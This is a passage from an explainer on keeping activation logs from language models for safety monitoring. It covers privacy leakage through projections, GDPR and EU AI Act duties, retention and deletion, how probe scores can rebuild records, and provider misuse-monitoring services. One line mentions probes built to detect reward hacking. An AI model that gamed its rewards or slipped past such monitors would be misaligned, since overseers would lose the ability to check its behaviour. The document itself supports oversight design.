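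How much a compressed log reveals also depends on the type of projection matrix. *Randomness Efficient Fast-Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform with Applications in Differential Privacy and Compressed Sensing* (2014) proved that several well-known sparse projections do not preserve differential privacy, even though they preserve distances. For example, if each input coordinate affects only ten output numbers, an output with more than ten non-zero numbers reveals that the input had at least two non-zero coordinates. A dense Gaussian matrix hides this because it makes every output number non-zero whether the input has one non-zero coordinate or several.

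### Activation logs under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An activation record stored with an account number probably qualifies even if nobody can recover the text, because it concerns an identifiable user. The record may still qualify without the account number, because the regulation considers any means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person, and a provider that has the model could recover a name from the activations.

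Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organization that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. By that reasoning, an activation log could be personal data for the model's provider but not for a storage company that has only encrypted records.

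No European court or regulator appears to have ruled on activation logs. In a 2024 paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data, not the activations a model computes from a user's prompt. They call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same legal duties should apply to activations and prompts.

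If the GDPR applies, the developer needs a legal basis for the log, can keep it only as long as its stated purpose requires, and often has to delete a user's records on request. Keeping the log to run probes that don't exist yet may be hard to defend because the purpose is so general. Investigating serious misuse for a fixed period is a more specific purpose.

The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but not of activations. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically record events that help to trace risks and monitor the system. Companies that provide or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it runs on a powerful model. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many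 of them, in some cases until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also document and report serious incidents, though the Act doesn't require them to store activations for this.

### Retention, access and deletion

Short retention is the simplest protection, because no one can steal or misuse deleted records. But it also removes much of the reason for keeping activations. A 30-day limit would have deleted July's activations before Goodfire published its reward-hacking probes in September. A compromise is to delete most records after 30 days and keep those connected to a known incident for longer.

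Developers can delete a user's records on request more easily if they encrypt each account's records with a separate key, since destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. But the log then has to link each record to an account, which makes users easier to identify. Removing an account from a running sum is harder, because the developer can subtract its activations only if they are still available. A probe trained on those activations may also need retraining.

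Access controls should cover probe results as well as the stored records. If a record has 512 numbers, the exact scores of 512 independent linear probes are enough to reconstruct it. An analyst who can run any probe and see the scores therefore has nearly the same access as one who can read the log. To limit this access, the system could review each probe before it runs and return only the texts that score above a threshold.

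Some customers have zero-retention agreements, which bar the provider from keeping their conversations. Under these agreements, Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers, which are much smaller and less revealing than activations. Anthropic says that in June 2026 it began requiring business customers with such agreements to accept data retention if they used its new Fable 5 model, and that it already stored conversations from consumer plans. The retention period was 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August, OpenAI began testing an alternative that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

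Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service for detecting misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Customers, not Anthropic, store the traffic data, using their own cloud storage and encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this data and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

The service entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the warnings contain no prompts or responses, and that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies once the data reach the customer's storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

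The service stores the model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. A developer could store compressed activations in the same way, but at 256 bytes per token they would take 64 times as much space as token identifiers, and the customer would pay for that space. The activations would add little privacy risk where the text is already in the same storage under the same keys. They would also add little for monitoring, as long as the provider still has the model and the customer allows the provider to replay the text.
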